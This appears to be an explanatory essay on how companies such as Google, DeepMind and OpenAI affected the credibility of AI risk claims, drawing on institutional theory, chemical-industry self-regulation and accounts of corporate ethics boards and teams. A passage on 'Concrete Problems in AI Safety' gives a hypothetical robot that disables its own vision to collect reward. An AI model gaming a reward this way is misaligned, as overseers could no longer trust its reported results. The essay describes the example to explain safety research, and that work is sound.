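# How Large Companies Have Made Claims About AI Risk More Credible or Less

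## Legitimacy, imitation and decoupling: the ideas the cases rest on

An AI risk claim is a claim that artificial intelligence may cause serious harm. Some of these harms already exist, as when hiring or lending software treats one group of applicants worse than another. Others are possible but disputed, such as a criminal using a model to help make a biological weapon, people losing control of systems more capable than themselves, or, at the extreme, human extinction. University researchers and campaigners were arguing about such harms before large companies said much about them. From the mid-2010s, large technology companies moved into AI in earnest, and some took up the claims, some ignored them and some attacked them.

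Some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are also among the most vocal in warning that those systems are dangerous. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence warning about human extinction in 2023, and companies issued further warnings in 2026. Some people find the danger more believable when the developers warn of it, because a company has every reason to play down the faults of its own product. Others find it less believable. They see the warnings as advertising for how powerful the product is, or as a bid for regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the companies it regulates, for instance because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply.

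Neither reaction settles whether AI is dangerous, because a firm's claim can be true or false whatever its motives. But the reactions do affect who takes the claim seriously. For about fifty years, sociologists working in institutional theory have studied closely related questions: how things come to count as proper, why organizations copy one another, and why their actions can drift from their promises.

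### Three kinds of legitimacy

Most researchers on the subject still start from *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), which defines legitimacy as a general perception that what someone does is desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of some community. Legitimacy depends on an audience's perception, so a claim need not be true to have it, and being true is not enough.

Suchman distinguished three forms of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. For example, a firm that sells safety testing has a reason to accept that AI needs testing. Moral legitimacy rests on the audience's sense that a thing is right. Cognitive legitimacy rests on comprehension. The audience can make sense of the thing and eventually takes it for granted, as an architect takes for granted that buildings can burn.

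These forms can move in opposite directions, which explains part of the split among listeners. When the head of an AI company warns of losing control of AI, the idea sounds less like science fiction, and its cognitive legitimacy rises. But the warning can also lower its moral legitimacy among people who ask why the speaker keeps building AI. Listeners can therefore disagree more after hearing the same warning, because they are judging different things.

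Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, reviewed 1,299 publications on the concept to clarify it. They would drop "desirable" from the definition because it blurs legitimacy with status and reputation. They also replace the choice between legitimate and illegitimate with four states. An organization is "accepted" when nobody thinks to question it, "proper" when somebody has examined and approved it, "debated" when people actively disagree about it, and "illegitimate" when its audience rejects it. A food company might be accepted by shoppers and proper in the eyes of the state inspector who visits every year. They write about organizations but allow that much of their proposal may apply to other subjects. Among claims about AI risk, "debated" fits the claim that AI could cause human extinction. The claim that hiring software can discriminate is nearer to "proper",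 because investigators can test a given system and count the errors.

Their chapter also recalls an older distinction between two kinds of attack. In a performance challenge, critics accuse an organization of failing at what it set out to do, while in a value challenge they dispute whether it should be doing it at all. An AI company that breaks a safety promise faces a performance challenge, but keeping its promises will not answer critics who think nobody should build such systems, because they are making a value challenge.

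Thaler and colleagues (2026) place *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* in a line of research that treats legitimacy as a mixture of a person's own judgement and the collective judgements around that person. Most people probably judge AI risk claims this way. Someone with no view on neural networks can still notice whether the people who run the industry appear to treat the danger as real or laugh at it.

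### How a new category wins acceptance

Before people can weigh a claim about an unfamiliar kind of danger, they need a category for that danger. Researchers who study markets use the term "category legitimation" for the process by which people come to recognize a new kind of thing and then accept it.

In *How New Market Categories Emerge*, Navis and Glynn (2010) followed satellite radio in the United States from 1990, when a start-up asked the Federal Communications Commission for radio spectrum, to the end of 2005. After seven years of resistance from established broadcasters, the commission licensed only two firms, XM and Sirius, so Navis and Glynn could study the whole category closely. They coded 238 press releases and 243 reports by stock analysts, tracked the two firms' share prices, and searched the headlines of three national newspapers.

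The firms were rivals from the start, but in public they gave almost the same message. Sirius had all its satellites in space five months before XM, and presented this as progress for satellite radio. When XM beat it to a partnership with General Motors, Sirius welcomed the deal, saying that any car with a satellite radio helped both firms. Both explained satellite radio by comparing it to something familiar, promising to do for radio what cable had done for television. Both also drew credibility from large, well-known partners.

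In 2002, sound quality reached the promised standard, big retailers stocked the radios and subscriptions took off. Sirius began calling itself "the premier" satellite broadcaster, and XM called itself "the leading" one. In 1999–2001 the average press release contained 0.43 statements about the firms' shared identity and 0.02 about what set one apart. In 2003–2005 the figures were zero and 0.77. Headlines that named satellite radio but neither firm fell from 9.8 to 4.5 per cent of the coverage. The two share prices had moved more or less together until mid-2002, when investors began to price them separately. Navis and Glynn interpret 2002 as the point when the firms moved from building the category to competing for positions within it.

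This account fits a danger less well than a new product. Navis and Glynn took widespread sale as their sign of acceptance. A danger isn't sold, so its acceptance has to be judged by other signs, such as a law, a research budget or opinion poll answers, and these need not agree with one another. A danger can also be harder to prove. A working radio showed that satellite radio was feasible, but the gravest claims about AI risk concern events that have not happened and that nobody wants to cause as a test. The companies' interests are less clear too. XM and Sirius plainly stood to gain if people accepted satellite radio. An AI company that endorses claims about AI's dangers supports a charge against itself, which may lead to regulation and lost customers, or may benefit the company by making it look both powerful and responsible. Outsiders can't tell which from its words alone.

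Some of this pattern may apply to AI risk. The signatories of the 2023 statement compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, much as satellite radio was compared to cable. The satellite case also suggests that companies vouch for the danger together while its legitimacy is in doubt, then compete over who handles it best once it is accepted. But Navis and Glynn expected their model to hold where a category has clear boundaries and firms need it accepted in order to survive, and they doubted that it would extend to ill-defined categories. AI risk is very ill-defined, ranging from unfair lending decisions to extinction, so the sequence should be checked against the record before anyone relies on it.

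### Why organizations grow alike

Sociologists call a group of organizations that take account of one another an organizational field. The AI field includes developers, regulators, outside evaluators, funders, critics and the press. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), DiMaggio and Powell asked why organizations in a field become so similar and proposed that efficiency is often not the reason. They called the tendency toward similarity isomorphism and described three routes to it.

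Coercive pressure comes from those with power over an organization, such as the state or a large customer that buys only from certified suppliers. Mimetic pressure arises when managers are uncertain what works and copy a peer that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people with the same training bring the same idea of good practice to the organizations that hire them.

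Suppose three rival AI companies publish similar frontier safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what safeguards it will apply when a model reaches them. A government may have asked for them, the second and third companies may have copied the first because nobody knew what such a document should contain, or the same small circle of safety researchers may have written all three. These explanations leave different evidence, such as a dated official request, borrowed wording or authors who changed employers, but the evidence overlaps. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, describe research on a bank that imitated the practices of firms from which it had hired executives, which looks like a mix of copying and professionals bringing their norms with them.

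Researchers have tended to attribute similarities between companies to copying too readily. In 1999, the sociologists Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein showed that imitation had drawn far more than its share of attention among the three routes, and that a pattern that looks like imitation can equally come from unmeasured pressure by a powerful party. Nearly two decades later, Boxenbaum and Jonsson still describe imitation as the most studied of the three. For AI companies, the lesson is to look for pressure from a regulator, investor or large customer before concluding that one firm followed another.

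A more basic weakness is that few studies check whether organizations in a field have converged. Most assume that they have and ask how it happened. Boxenbaum and Jonsson report that the results depend on what a researcher measures. One team found that British public bodies largely complied with outside pressure but converged much less on a common practice. As American higher education matured, colleges' programmes became less alike. Similar titles on company documents are therefore weak evidence of similar conduct.

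Imitation also makes claims about AI risk harder to judge. Each company that adopts a safety practice makes the danger look better established to outsiders. But if the later adopters were only copying, ten companies provide little more evidence of danger than the first one did. Likewise, companies that only copy one another's scepticism add little evidence that the danger is small.

### When practice parts from policy

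Institutional theory's account of the gap between what organizations say and what they do begins with Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They observed that many of the offices, programmes and procedures on an organization chart exist because society expects a modern organization to have them. They called these shared beliefs myths, meaning rules that people take for granted as the rational way to do something, whatever their effect on the work. A personnel department or a research and development unit can be a myth in this sense, and having one, they wrote, "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence".

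When the approved structure gets in the way of the work, or two audiences want incompatible structures, an organization can keep the structure for show and carry on as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. It succeeds only while outsiders show what Meyer and Rowan called "confidence and good faith" and do not look too closely. Boxenbaum and Jonsson infer that an organization with something to hide will avoid inspection, or try to control who inspects and how. For example, an AI company might appoint an ethics board and never send it a product decision. Critics would call that safety washing, their term for using safety language or activity to gain trust without a matching reduction in risk. The terms on which a company allows outside access are therefore evidence of how credible its claims are.

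A gap between policy and practice can arise without deceit. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 169 interviews with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaign groups, regulators and unions. It compared firms within industries, in groups of two or three that each included at least one firm that carried out its social responsibility policy and one that mostly did not. Where outsiders could not see into the firm, decoupling was deliberate and depended on whether managers thought compliance served the firm. Where outsiders made contradictory demands, it was more often unplanned, because managers disagreed about what their critics expected and local units improvised. AI companies face both conditions, since outsiders see little of what happens inside them, and some critics want them to slow down while others want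 them to release more and restrict less.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that means-ends decoupling was more common and more important than the policy-practice decoupling on which this discussion had focused. In policy-practice decoupling, which Meyer and Rowan described, an organization adopts a policy and does something else. In means-ends decoupling, the organization carries out its policy faithfully, but the policy does not achieve its purpose. For example, an AI developer might promise to run a fixed set of tests for dangerous capabilities before every release and run every one, even though the tests cannot detect the capability that matters. A reporter could not catch the company lying about the tests, because it would have kept its promise. When the link between means and ends is unclear, Bromley and Powell expect organizations to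 become more complex internally, keep reforming without end, and divert money and staff from their main goals.

Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argues that narrowing the gap between policy and practice can widen the gap between means and ends. A field is opaque when observers have trouble seeing what its members do, working out what causes what, and measuring results. Wijen's example is voluntary sustainability standards, such as those behind labels on fish, timber and coffee. Opacity makes cheating easier, so the people who run a standard respond with concrete, uniform rules, strong incentives and prescribed best practices. These make members comply. But fields are usually opaque because their causes are tangled and their local conditions vary, and uniform rules suit such fields badly. The rules also discourage members from using their own judgement about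 how to reach the goal.

Wijen's argument is conceptual. It uses the standards as illustration and does not test its claims, and the evidence Wijen cites on whether such standards work is mixed. Wijen argues that rules designed with the whole system in mind, members who adopt the goal as their own, and separate rules for separate niches should all soften the conflict. Applied to AI, the argument implies that the promises outsiders can most easily verify, those with a fixed list of tests and a fixed threshold, may also age worst as the systems change. A company that loosens a promise could be escaping an obligation or fixing a bad rule, and the change in the text will look much the same either way.

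### A worked case: Responsible Care

There is quantitative evidence from the chemical industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt. The codes covered more than a hundred management practices but set no pollution targets. Each member graded itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. In the period that researchers first studied, the association expelled no members for falling short.

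King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, asked whether members of the Responsible Care program reduced their pollution faster than other chemical firms. In theory, shame among peers, new professional norms and shared know-how might lead members to improve even without penalties. But poor performers might also join to hide their records, since shared membership makes it harder for outsiders to tell good firms from bad. King and Lenox call this effect a smoke screen.

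Their sample covered about 1,500 firms with 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and because members were large they accounted for roughly a third of the facilities. The data came from a public register in which American plants must report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its danger, using the quantity at which the law requires a report of an accidental spill. The weight is one divided by that quantity:

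weighted emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity in pounds)

Arsenic has a reportable quantity of one pound and isopropyl alcohol one of 5,000, so releasing a pound of arsenic counts the same as releasing 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A firm's score was the average over its plants, weighted by size, and its relative improvement was the fall in that score from one year to the next. They also measured the percentage fall in a firm's total emissions, dividing the fall by the average of the two years, so a firm that goes from 100 units to 80 has improved by 20 divided by 90, or about 22 per cent.

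Dirtier firms were more likely to join the programme than cleaner ones in the same line of business. Members then improved their relative score more slowly than non-members. This difference was statistically significant in the basic analysis, but not when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. That stricter method removes fixed differences between firms, but relies only on data from the minority that joined or left during the period. It is therefore safer to conclude that the programme did not speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it down. Total weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report large reductions. But the acceleration after 1990 took place among non-members, while members kept improving at about their old pace.

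The study had several acknowledged weaknesses. Its models explained little of the variation between firms, and members might have looked worse by comparison because they reported their emissions more honestly. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also objected that firms choose whether to join, which could bias the comparison in either direction. They repeated the exercise on 1,523 firms and 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. To correct for this bias, they used features of a firm's other plants, which affect whether the firm joins but should not affect pollution at the plant being studied. They again found no reduction attributable to membership. In several versions of the analysis, members' air pollution, weighted for toxicity and adjusted for plant size, rose by 7 to 9 per cent relative to comparable non-members, while the average plant's fell by 6 per cent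 a year. Two studies using different methods thus found that the programme, as it stood before 2002, did not make its members cleaner.

The emissions data cannot show which gap existed. A firm could have signed the codes and ignored them, which would be policy-practice decoupling. It could also have followed them fully and polluted as before, because the pollution code called for ongoing reductions of waste without specifying how much or what kind. King and Lenox note that a drive to use less office paper might have satisfied it.

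They also offer a reason why an industry would build a programme like this. The companies shared a reputation and feared for it. Pollution hurt them only so far as it hurt that reputation, and a trade association can protect a reputation by working on perceptions without fixing the problem. Their contrasting case is the nuclear power industry's own safety body, which others have credited with reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members, and it was backed by a government regulator with the power to shut a plant down. Andrew King, writing later for the Tuck School of Business in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, listed the features of programmes that work. The first two were outside pressure strong enough to discipline members and impartial checks on compliance. Responsible Care had neither in the 1990s, though it introduced third-party certification in 2002.

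All of this depended on the emissions register. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable register and no agreed unit for measuring danger. Evidence about AI companies therefore has to come from dated promises, observable decisions, leaked or published documents and the testimony of people who were there.

### Questions for each case

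The same five questions apply to a company that warns of danger and to a company that scoffs at it.

- Who endorsed or attacked the claim, and which harm did they mean? A company can take discrimination seriously and dismiss extinction, or the reverse, and an endorsement of one lends little to the other.
- What did it cost them? Signing a statement is cheap. Delaying a product, accepting a binding rule or losing staff over the matter is not, and a cost that the speaker could not easily recover is harder to explain as publicity.
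- Did independent voices agree, and how independent were they? Scientists with no stake in a company count for more here than its grantees, its former employees or rivals who copied its position.
- How did audiences respond? Officials, journalists, investors and the general public may answer differently, and a claim can gain ground with a legislature in the same month that it loses ground with the press.
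- Did practice follow? A broken promise and a kept promise that achieved nothing call for different evidence, and so does a promise that the company rewrote before the moment came to keep it.

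## Safety and ethics teams inside large companies, 2014 to 2021

The claim that people could lose control of advanced AI had advocates, institutions and donors before any large company took it up. From the early 2000s, a small network of philosophers, programmers and philanthropists argued that a very capable system with the wrong goal would be hard to stop. Two of its centres were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, whose director, Nick Bostrom, published the widely read book *Superintelligence* in 2014. The network debated on web forums, advised students on careers and later ran forecasting projects and prize competitions. Few members built AI systems, and the network had little standing among the people who did.

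Companies could lend standing to claims about AI risk. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference for advocates, academics and industry figures. One evening session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", dealt with the idea that an AI might rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability. Bostrom spoke, as did the entrepreneur Elon Musk and a computer scientist from Cornell. Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind and by then worked for Google, sat on the panel with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

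### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, on 26 January 2014. DeepMind's founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can match people across most kinds of thinking. The price was about $500 million according to Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*, and $600 million according to *DeepMind and Google*, a later investigation in The Economist's magazine *1843*. The deal reportedly included an odd condition, that Google set up an ethics board. Popular Science's writer did not know what that meant.

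DeepMind's reported condition that Google set up an ethics board drew attention to the danger of AI, even though nobody outside knew what the board would do. Within two weeks, Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked what DeepMind feared so much that it had insisted on one. The possibilities they considered were a basic precaution, a last attempt to save humanity and a plain improvement to Google's search engine. If the reports were right, the board was better evidence of sincere worry than a press release would have been, because a seller who bargains for a safeguard has less bargaining power left for other terms. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, described the worry in modest terms, saying in an interview that 9to5Google quoted that the team was still playing Atari games but had reached "the first rungs".

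There is much less evidence about what the board did. Three years after the sale, The Guardian reported that DeepMind had consistently refused to say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met. The newspaper had asked repeatedly and received one answer on the record, at a press conference in January 2016. Hassabis said then that the company had convened the board, that it was "progressing very well" and that it was internal.

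Later reports concerned who would control DeepMind's most powerful work. Futurism, summarising the *1843* investigation, described an ethics board controlled by Hassabis and the original team rather than Google. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's managers had spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure and that Google had ended the talks (reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*). According to Fudzilla (2021), an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had since moved to Google, and Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, had places in that process. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored different structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy".

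Much of this account comes from anonymous insiders, and the companies never published the terms of the 2014 agreement, but the outline is consistent. DeepMind's founders bargained for a check on Google, their new owner. Outsiders could not see whether it worked, and in 2021 Google executives ran the ethics review.

### OpenAI and a list of ordinary problems

In December 2015 Musk, the investor Sam Altman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory, with pledges of $1 billion. They promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole, free from the need to earn a financial return. Musk has since said that one reason was Google's lead after it bought DeepMind. OpenAI's founding complicates the comparison with satellite radio, whose rivals promoted the category together before competing with each other. OpenAI presented itself as the safer developer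 while most computer scientists still thought the danger was remote and some prominent industry figures were mocking it. It added a profit-making arm in 2019, and later created and then dissolved a team for controlling superhuman systems.

The paper that probably did most to carry the worry into mainstream computer science appeared in June 2016. Three of its six authors worked at Google and one at OpenAI, and the other two were at Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant harm that nobody intended and that results from a badly designed system. They sorted accidents by the point at which the design goes wrong. A designer may give the system the wrong objective, may have the right objective but be unable to check it often enough, or may have the right objective and train the system on too little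 or unsuitable experience. They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route, which is a negative side effect.
- Rewarded for an office with no visible mess, it turns off its own vision. This is reward hacking.
- It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask a person about every object, so it needs what the authors called scalable oversight.
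- While learning to mop it puts a wet mop into an electrical socket, a failure of safe exploration.
- Habits that it learned in an office prove dangerous on a factory floor, because the setting differs from its training. Researchers call this distributional shift.

The treatment of side effects shows how the restatement worked. If s₀ is the state of the room when the robot starts and sᵢ is its state now, the simplest remedy is to reduce the robot's reward as the distance between them, d(sᵢ, s₀), grows. But the robot would then also try to stop anyone else from changing the room. A better rule compares the future that the robot's actions will produce with the future that would follow under a passive policy, π_null, such as standing still, so that changes that would have happened anyway don't count. Standing still is not always harmless, though, since a robot that stops moving while carrying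 a heavy box may drop it. The result also depends on how the designer measures distance, because a spinning fan can count as either a constant feature of the room or a constant change.

None of these problems requires a superintelligent machine. Bostrom and others had asked how to tell a system far more intelligent than people what people really want, and a graduate student could now study a small version of that question with a simulated robot and a vase. Amodei and colleagues wrote that talk of extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative and that it was usually more productive to discuss practical problems with current methods. They expected those problems to matter more as systems became more autonomous and began to control things such as industrial processes directly.

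In Suchman's terms, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) raised the cognitive legitimacy of the accident claim, because it described accidents in terms machine-learning researchers already used and gave them problems to work on. Researchers have since cited it thousands of times. But it also narrowed the claim, since a reader could accept all five problems and still dismiss the risk of extinction. The paper called small accidents a very concrete threat and the risk of larger ones harder to gauge. Company researchers had therefore endorsed the view that machine-learning systems can fail in harmful and unexpected ways, and anyone who cited the paper as the industry's endorsement of the extinction claim overstated its conclusions.

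Amodei and colleagues had closer ties to the earlier advocates than their employers' names suggest, and did not reach the same worry unaided. They credited earlier informal discussion of "low impact" agents for a version of the side-effects problem, and described reward hacking as a generalisation of an older problem called wireheading, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had studied. A Future of Life Institute grant had supported one author, Paul Christiano, and the acknowledgements thank Legg and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. The group added its expertise, a set of proposed experiments and the standing of two well-known laboratories. The paper required little of the companies, since it neither delayed a product nor bound anybody to a rule.

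Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI in September 2016, promising to study good practice and discuss AI's effects with outsiders. Apple and OpenAI joined the next year, as did academics and civil-society groups. The partnership covered harms ranging from unfair decisions to safety and made it normal for competitors to discuss them in public, but it could not make a member change a product. In October 2020 the digital-rights group Access Now resigned, writing that it had not seen the partnership change its corporate members' attitudes. Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in the 1990s, the partnership depended on members' goodwill, but unlike that program, it did not ask them to follow detailed codes.

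### Principles, and a council that lasted nine days

While researchers worked on accidents, journalists, academics and company employees were documenting harms that AI already caused, such as facial recognition that made more mistakes on darker-skinned women. Companies answered largely with statements of principle. By 2019 the ethicists Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena had counted 84 documents of ethical guidance for AI from companies, governments and other bodies. Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and promised in them not to build AI for weapons. Google dropped that promise in 2025, and Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, reports that in 2026 the company signed a military deal without restrictions against autonomous weapons. Turner campaigned against the deal, which makes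 the account partisan, but also gave up a job over it.

In March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of outsiders who would help it apply its AI principles. MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019) reported that the members would include a philosopher, an economist, a public policy expert and several technical researchers. The council would review Google's projects and write reports on whether any broke the principles. It had no fixed agenda and no veto. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, said the reports would "help keep us honest".

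Google dissolved its external AI ethics council in 2019, nine days after announcing it and before it had written a report. More than two thousand Google employees had signed a letter against the appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, had withdrawn.

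The design of Google's advisory council was a more serious problem than the choice of members, which drew most of the anger. Eight uncontroversial experts would have had no more authority. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) point out in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* that the members were unpaid, would have met four times a year and could give only advice, which Google's development teams were free to ignore.

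An advisory body can still put pressure on the company it advises. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, 2023) describes the ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment. After three years, nine of the board's eleven members resigned because Axon had announced Taser-equipped drones for use in schools without consulting them. Axon put the project on hold. The members couldn't veto the drones, but by resigning they publicly showed their disapproval, which mattered because they had worked with the company for years. Google's council had no time to build up that kind of influence.

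By the end of 2019 critics were calling the pattern "ethics washing", after "greenwashing", in which a firm advertises a concern for the environment that its conduct doesn't match. Biddle and colleagues reviewed how scholars use the term and found that they apply it when an organization signals a commitment to ethics but its intentions or behaviour do not sufficiently match the signal. They based their own definition on behaviour alone, because outsiders can observe behaviour but can only guess at intentions. Under this definition, a company that behaves badly but never advertises its ethics is not ethics washing. A company can be ethics washing even if its ethics staff are entirely sincere.

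### The departure of Timnit Gebru

Google also employed researchers to study these harms. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on bias in facial recognition, co-led its Ethical AI team. In late 2020 Gebru wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others on the dangers of very large language models, the technology that now runs chatbots. The paper discussed the models' environmental impact, the biases they absorb from internet text and how easily readers mistake fluent output for understanding. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru asked them to explain the decision and said that without an explanation she would discuss a date for leaving. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, while Gebru maintains that the company fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper had reached internal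 reviewers too late and had ignored relevant research.

More than a thousand Google employees signed a protest within days. In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had broken its rules on moving files. That May, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted on Slashdot, Google announced plans to double the size of its AI ethics research team.

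Adding staff does not address the objection that Gebru's case raised. Google had funded and publicised research on harms, but the conflict arose over research on a technology central to its own plans. Outsiders already had reason to be cautious about a company's reassuring research. After Gebru's departure, they also had to consider that a company might withhold its critical research.

The episode made the paper's claim about language models more credible than Google's approval could have. Gebru had access to the technology and lost her job in the dispute, so it was hard to call the paper an advertisement. The publicity also brought it far more readers than a conference paper normally gets. None of this makes the paper's arguments correct, and Dean's complaint about missing research was one that reviewers often raise. But after that, companies had a harder time convincing people that their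 own ethics teams were dealing with a problem.

### What ethics staff said about their work

The public cases concern crises at one company, so they can't show what ethics teams ordinarily do. Two interview studies give a better picture of this.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars. Most of the interviewees were current or former members of responsible-AI teams at technology and consulting firms with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The lead author approached more than 150 people, and many refused, often because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. One of the four authors worked at Google.

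Colleagues were mostly friendly to the ethics staff, but that made little difference. Product managers decided how to spend time and money, and managers higher up set launch dates. Teams tended to ask for an ethics review after they had trained a model, when any serious objection would delay the launch. Companies rewarded people for numbers such as revenue and monthly users, but they had no agreed measure of fairness. One engineer responded to a fairness tool by asking whether the passing mark was 80 or 85 per cent. Frequent reorganizations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on to get anything done.

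A director at one company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed the fairness team, because the company was well managed and such issues "rarely surface". Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six answered, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. The sample is too small and informal to generalise from, but it suggests that some teams mattered little to the people whose products they were supposed to improve.

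The interviewees thought speaking up put their careers at risk, and many mentioned Gebru. One who had started his company's ethics work left because he expected to have to expose any serious problem himself, without protection. Interviewees said the pressure was often worse for people from marginalised groups, who were also among those most committed to the work.

Ali and colleagues found the gap between policy and practice that Meyer and Rowan had described, but they concluded that the jobs were not only for show, because their interviewees did sometimes change products. They called these interviewees "ethics entrepreneurs", people who lacked authority and got results by persuasion. One of them, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. Dave, who worked on trust and safety, found out who had the most influence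 in a team and made sure that person was in the room when he presented his results.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) examines what such efforts achieve. Between February and July 2023, the researchers interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at eight American companies. Half of the interviewees had worked at social media firms and half at firms that sell to businesses. The field had matured since the events of 2019 and 2020, but it was also losing jobs, and several participants lost theirs shortly before or after taking part. The researchers examined separately whether ethics staff could turn one-off efforts into standard practice and whether that practice then changed any products.

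Ethics staff had some success in making review and measurement part of product development. The more advanced companies required documentation and an ethics review before a product's release, alongside the usual privacy and security checks. Staff had also built reusable tools, such as a fairness measure that appeared automatically whenever engineers tested a change on users. Getting problems fixed was much harder because a fix, unlike a measurement, could delay a release or remove a feature. One applied scientist, called in before a major launch, was told that the product would ship in three months and that "it doesn't matter what you find", even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

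That result resembles Bromley and Powell's means-ends decoupling. A company in this position could honestly report that every product had gone through an ethics review.

Individual employees narrowed the gap in some cases. When one product team refused to limit sensitive uses of a generative system, the ethics staff got it to accept stricter rules for other parts of the system. At another company, product leaders and executives wanted to show users less political and civic content of every kind, and an integrity team argued that some of it had social value. An engineer who had devised a way to sort sensitive content during a period of public unrest later expanded it into a broader project. When a product team gave the ethics staff no proper way to test its system, the staff wrote programs to collect the outputs.

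Ahlawat and colleagues found that three arguments worked best for getting ethics work done: that the law required a change, that it would improve the product, or that a public scandal had made it urgent. One participant said that one lawyer citing a regulation could override any resistance from executives. Harms that fitted none of these arguments were unlikely to be addressed. Another participant said there was "virtually no way" to get the work done if there was no legal risk in the near or medium term and the fix would hurt the product's results. The researchers called the limited work that was possible "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the engineers' term for the most basic version of a product that a company can release.

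Both studies rely on what ethics staff remembered and were willing to say, and neither checked their accounts against company records. Staff with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, but they may also have overstated their own successes. Even so, the two studies agree on the main obstacles.

Smaller companies also face pressure to make public claims that don't match their practice, and sometimes the practice is more careful than the claims. Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 young AI companies. Many valued careful science and privately disliked the term "AI" for its vagueness, but used it to market their products because investors and customers expected it.

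### Tests for a working ethics office

Biddle and colleagues asked how someone without inside knowledge could tell whether an ethics office is merely symbolic, meaning that it advertises ethical values and changes nothing. They judge an office by its power, using a 1971 theory of how departments gain influence within organizations. An office has power if it meets three conditions, each to at least some degree. It must help the organization cope with uncertainty, for example over how regulators or the public will react to a product. It must be hard to replace. And it must be central, so that its work connects with other units' work and the organization would soon struggle without it.

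A journalist, auditor or regulator could ask a company several kinds of questions about its ethics office. Some help establish whether the office is real, such as which values it promotes and whether it turns them into specific requirements for development teams. Others concern its power, such as whether a project needs its approval, whether it has ever refused approval and whether other units obey it. The rest cover its money, staff and access to information, and who oversees it. These questions help to identify an office that has power but too few people for its task, one that applies its principles only when convenient, or one that has come to cover up misconduct.

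The researchers also proposed a rule for interpreting silence. They argued that a company that advertises its ethics has a duty to answer honest questions about them, so refusing to answer, or replying with a link to marketing material, is a reason to suspect ethics washing, though the suspicion may be wrong. A refusal from a company that has never advertised its ethics is not a reason for suspicion, and outsiders may have to admit that they don't know.

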